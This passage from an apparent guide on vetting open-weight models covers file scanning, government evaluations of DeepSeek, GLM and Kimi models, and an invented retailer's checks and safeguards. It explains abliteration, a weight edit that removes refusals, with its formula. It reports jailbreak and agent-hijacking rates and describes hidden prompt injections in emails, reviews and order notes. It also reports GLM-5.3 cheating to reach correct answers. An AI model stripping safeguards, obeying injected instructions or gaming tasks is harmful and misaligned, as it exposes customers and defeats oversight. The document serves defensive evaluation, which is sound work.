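A file scan can also pass a model that has lost its refusals. One way to remove them is abliteration, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and removes it from the weights. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction, and W is a table of weights that contributes to this activity, the edit is

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

For example, let r be the column (1, 0) and let W have the rows (2, 3) and (4, 5). Then rᵀW is (2, 3), and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (4, 5). The table can no longer add anything in the direction of r, but the rest of its output is the same.

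Like the PoisonGPT edit, this is a rank-1 change. The new file has the same size and layout as the old one and contains no code for a file scanner to find. Its hash is different, but any harmlessly fine-tuned copy would also have a different hash.

Anthropic tried this on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the altered model refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that stripping the model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

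Content testing exposes this kind of change quickly because testers don't have to guess a trigger. If a model answers 80% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses five in a row is 0.03% (0.2⁵).

### What static inspection is good for

OWASP and the scanner makers disagree about static inspection. OWASP says in its 2025 text that static inspection offers little assurance about models, while Promptfoo calls static scanning "necessary but not sufficient". Much of the disagreement comes from the word "model", which can mean the weights alone or everything in the repository.

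OWASP is right about the weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Promptfoo accepts this and lists subtle backdoors and weakened safety training among the things a static scan can't detect. Its scanner does look for unusual weights that might indicate a backdoor, but Promptfoo gives no detection rate for this check. A warning justifies a closer look, but the absence of a warning is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

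The scanner makers are right about the rest of the repository. A malicious pickle file does its damage while loading, so testing the model's answers would come too late. Reading the chat template can also reveal a backdoor whose trigger is too rare for 10,000 tests to catch.

Configuration files can also reveal where a model came from. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, its configuration files revealed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Anyone can edit a configuration file, so this evidence is better for exposing a base model the publisher didn't mention than for confirming one it did.

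OWASP is dismissive of static inspection in its remark, but it also recommends hashes, signatures and an inventory of components, none of which involve running the model. It is fair to call scans necessary for downloaded models, because the organisation needs to find dangerous code before it loads the file. The word is too strong for hosted models, which give the customer no files to scan.

OWASP also recommends extensive adversarial testing, especially for the organisation's intended uses, because an attacker can tune a model to do well on published benchmarks.

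### What the US government found in DeepSeek's models

Some governments test open-weight models and publish the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) in September 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the results don't describe the service DeepSeek sells.

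CAISI tested models for agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection that reaches an agent through emails, websites or other outside data. DeepSeek's most secure model followed the injected instructions 12 times as often as the US models on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). GovConExec adds that hijacked agents often sent phishing emails or stole login details in the test environment. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked, since rates of 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% would both give a ratio of 12.

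CAISI also tried public jailbreaks. GovConExec reports that DeepSeek answered 94% of malicious requests and the US models 8%, while TechRepublic gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models. Both reports show a large gap, but the 94% falls just outside TechRepublic's range, so they may refer to different models or tests.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek also lagged in performance and cost. An article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, objected that CAISI left out newer DeepSeek models and compared prices for API access without mentioning that users can run DeepSeek's weights themselves. Only the first objection bears on the security results, because a newer model may be easier or harder to hijack.

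Of the US models compared, only gpt-oss had public weights, so a company that wanted to run its own model could not have chosen the others. The comparison is therefore more useful for choosing between a downloadable model and a hosted one than for choosing among downloadable models.

### Newer government tests

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran an 8-bit version, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI checked for set-up mistakes by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Matching scores make a badly broken copy unlikely, but neither test measures refusals.

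| Test | Method | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known hijacking attacks | The best of 31 public attacks for each of four malicious tasks, hidden in emails, calendar events or documents | No successful hijack |
| New hijacking attacks | A program searches for attacks suited to each model, using one task and one hiding place | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models |
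| Malicious cyber questions | 30 requests, tried without a jailbreak and then with the best of 30 public ones | Refused most of them both ways |
| Writing attack code as an agent | Ten tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, with and without jailbreaks | Answered more often than the US models |

The hijacking results show why a search is useful even after a fixed test. A company that tried only the public attacks would have concluded that nobody could hijack GLM-5.2. The cyber results depend on the form of the request. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but helped with every attack-code task, so a company that plans to use a model as an agent has to test it as an agent.

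In these security tests, CAISI left the providers' filters on for the US models but added none to GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 results therefore show how the model performs when a company runs the weights without added protection. The comparison doesn't show which developer trained its model better, and a company could narrow the gap with its own filters. CAISI did not test copies with their refusals removed, which would be easier to misuse. The evaluation included no file scan or backdoor search.

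The latest tests have focused on how well models can attack computers. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same on narrow cyber tasks. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In an attack on a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

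The result suggests that a hijacked model with access to a weakly defended network could do more than give bad answers. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. The institutes published the assessment on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so it doesn't verify any file that users downloaded later.

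Small differences between such scores mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a test of writing attack code in CAISI's assessment and 24% on the same test in the joint assessment, perhaps because the settings differed.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. In the team's own tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat would be more convincing. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

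Companies may get fewer of these reports from the US. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, reported that CAISI, now renamed, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The story says Congress began asking about this in August, but the GLM-5.3 assessment appeared in September, so publication either stopped only partly at first or stopped later. In any case, a government is unlikely to have tested the fine-tuned, compressed copy that a company wants to use.

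The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The trigger calculation supports the general point, but it applies equally to models from any country and is not evidence that any particular model has a backdoor.

### One model taken through the checks

In this invented example, a furniture retailer wants an agent that answers customers' questions, looks up orders and issues small refunds. An employee finds a promising model on Hugging Face. An unknown uploader made it by fine-tuning an open-weight model with eight billion parameters on customer-service conversations, then compressed its weights to 4 bits and saved it as a GGUF file.

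**Identity.** The retailer starts from the original developer's website, follows its link to the official repository and confirms that the base model exists under a suitable licence. It downloads the uploader's file by its full revision hash, stores a copy and records the file's SHA-256 hash. A false name or an unsuitable licence would end the process. The settings match the claimed base model, but the uploader has provided no signature and no full-precision version that the retailer could compress itself. A bank might reasonably stop here, but the retailer continues and treats the file as untrusted.

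On an isolated machine, a reviewer lists the GGUF file's fields, checks for data after the last block of weights and compares the chat template with the developer's. The process would end if the reviewer found hidden programs or template instructions to run commands. The reviewer finds only an extra sentence in the template that tells the model to be a helpful shop assistant. The company uses the developer's template anyway, including in all later tests.

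**Dependencies.** The company lists the serving program and its libraries, checks their versions against vulnerability databases and pins them by hash. A serious flaw that an outsider could reach would delay the launch until the company had installed a fix or blocked access to the affected part. Such a flaw would not be a reason to reject the model.

The company runs a backdoor scanner on the model, first converting the file if the scanner can't read GGUF. It also compares the model's answers with the base model's. The company would end the process if it found a repeatable trigger for harmful behaviour. It finds none, but gives this result little weight because scanners can miss backdoors.

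To test content, the company writes 300 requests that the agent should refuse, such as a request for another customer's address. It decides in advance to reject the model if the model complies with more than 3% of them or does clearly worse than the base model. Promptfoo recommends this kind of comparison for fine-tuned models. The company compresses the official base model in the same way and gives both models the same template and system prompt, so that none of these can explain a difference in results.

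The base model complies with 6 requests (2%) and the fine-tuned copy with 21 (7%). If the two were equally safe, chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.3% of the time. The company stops the process and rejects the copy.

The company then fine-tunes the official base model on its own customer-service conversations and compresses the result. This is a new model, so it repeats every check. The identity check is now much easier because the company knows who did each step after the developer's release. The new model complies with five of the 300 requests (1.7%) and passes.

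**Adversarial testing.** Testers hide instructions in the order notes, emails and product reviews that the agent reads. They begin with published attacks and then search for new ones. They also check whether the agent keeps to its task. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 violating instructions, and advises testing for such violations before giving a model more access or independence.

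A long enough search will usually find an attack that works, so the company doesn't require the agent to resist every attack. It stops the launch if an attack leads to a harmful action that the surrounding software doesn't block. In one test, a hidden note makes the agent request a £400 refund, but the payment system rejects it because the limit is £50. In another, the agent reveals a different customer's address, and nothing blocks it. The developers change the order tool so that it returns only the records of the customer who is logged in, and the testers repeat the attacks. They don't need to scan the model file again because its hash hasn't changed.

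Later changes also require some checks again:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, merging or a different compression | Every check on the model |
| Chat template or system prompt | Reading the new text; content and adversarial tests |
| Serving program or library | Dependency check; a short set of content tests |
| New tool, data source or permission | Dependency check for any new software; adversarial tests |
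| Newly published software flaw | Dependency check |
| Newly published jailbreak | Adversarial tests with that method |

Promptfoo shows how to build such checks into a software release pipeline so that a failed scan or test blocks the release. People still have to set the limits and investigate failures.

### Limiting the damage when every check has missed something

The retailer's model could still contain a backdoor from the base model. The retailer therefore plans for malicious behavior and sets the model's limits in software that the model can't change.

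The agent has no shell access, and a separate program checks every action it requests. The program allows the agent only to look up orders and issue refunds. It takes the customer's identity from the login, so the agent can't substitute another customer's. Refunds are limited to £50 each and 20 a day in total, after which a member of staff has to approve them. A trigger might cause the model to request a thousand refunds, but the program would pay only 20 that day without staff approval.

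Network limits protect against harmful code as well as harmful answers. The server that runs the model accepts requests only from the chat application and can't open connections to the internet or to other company machines. A poisoned library running on it could not send out stolen passwords or open a reverse shell. The server also holds no passwords for other systems, and staff download new models on a different machine.

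A hijacked model could write an image link that contains a customer's details, and the customer's browser would send those details to the attacker when it tried to load the image. The company therefore displays answers in the chat window as plain text. It also keeps a record of the agent's actions and can switch the agent off and send customers to staff.

None of this stops the model from giving a false answer about a guarantee or treating some customers worse than others. To catch these problems, staff have to read a sample of conversations, and customers need a way to reach a person. A thief with a working trigger could also take up to £1,000 a day in small refunds, so somebody has to check the refund records every day.
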